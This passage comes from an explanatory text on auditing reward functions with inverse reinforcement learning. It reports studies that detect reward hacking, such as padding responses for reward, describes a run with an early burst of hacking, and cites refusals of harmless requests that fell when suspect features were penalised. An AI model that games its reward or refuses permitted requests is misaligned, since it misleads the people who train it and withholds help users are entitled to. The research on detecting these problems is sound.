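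Neither check can detect a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. Even when the more accurate judge was used for training, strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong models without it preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A held-out score should therefore use different criteria as well as a different judge.

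Reweighting can also raise the training score without any change in behaviour. A robot that always takes Fast earns 6.0 at w = 0.5 and 6.8 at w = 0.6. To avoid mistaking this for a change in behaviour, the developer can track each component separately or recalculate the total with one fixed set of weights.

A warning sign may be temporary. Damani and colleagues' Countdown-Code run recovered from an early burst of hacking, so stopping at the first alarm would have ended a successful run. Waiting also makes sense when a Lagrange multiplier cycles between 0.7 and 1.0. In maximum entropy IRL, weights can keep growing while their ratio stays the same, so the ratio is more useful to log. However, a log with no warning signs doesn't prove that the policy is safe. With the faulty flood sensor, the multiplier on safety would fall to zero, just as it would if the robot had become safe.

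### Auditing the reward behind a finished model

Researchers can also use IRL to audit training. Given a model before and after training, they infer a reward that explains what changed. This works whether the original reward was learned or written by hand.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish the trained model's response from four responses by the original model. The network's score serves as the inferred reward. In tests where they knew the real reward, its rank correlation with the inferred reward was 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the inferred reward won 48% of comparisons with the policies under audit, where 50% would mean a tie.

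They then split the inferred reward into smaller features and looked for those that were unusually high on known examples of reward hacking. The total from these features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules. For responses padded to gain reward, length alone reached 0.79, against 0.88 for the audit. Penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the audit needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed.

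In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) dealt with IRL's ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They audited models trained to avoid toxic language, adding evidence in five rounds. A policy trained on the average reward after round one learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the real reward.

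The distribution over rewards narrowed with each round, but this means only that fewer rewards still fitted the data. If the features or the model of the expert are wrong, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong reward. The method's uncertainty also correlated at 0.989 with how unusual a response was, so it is useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs. Part of that correlation comes from using a linear reward, whose uncertainty grows as the features move away from their average.

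Examining what a learned reward responds to can reveal errors that its scores don't show. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal block, the maps suggested that the reward network had learned a different cue. An agent following that reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal, and earned a true return of zero. No such object existed during training, so the training scores did not reveal the error.
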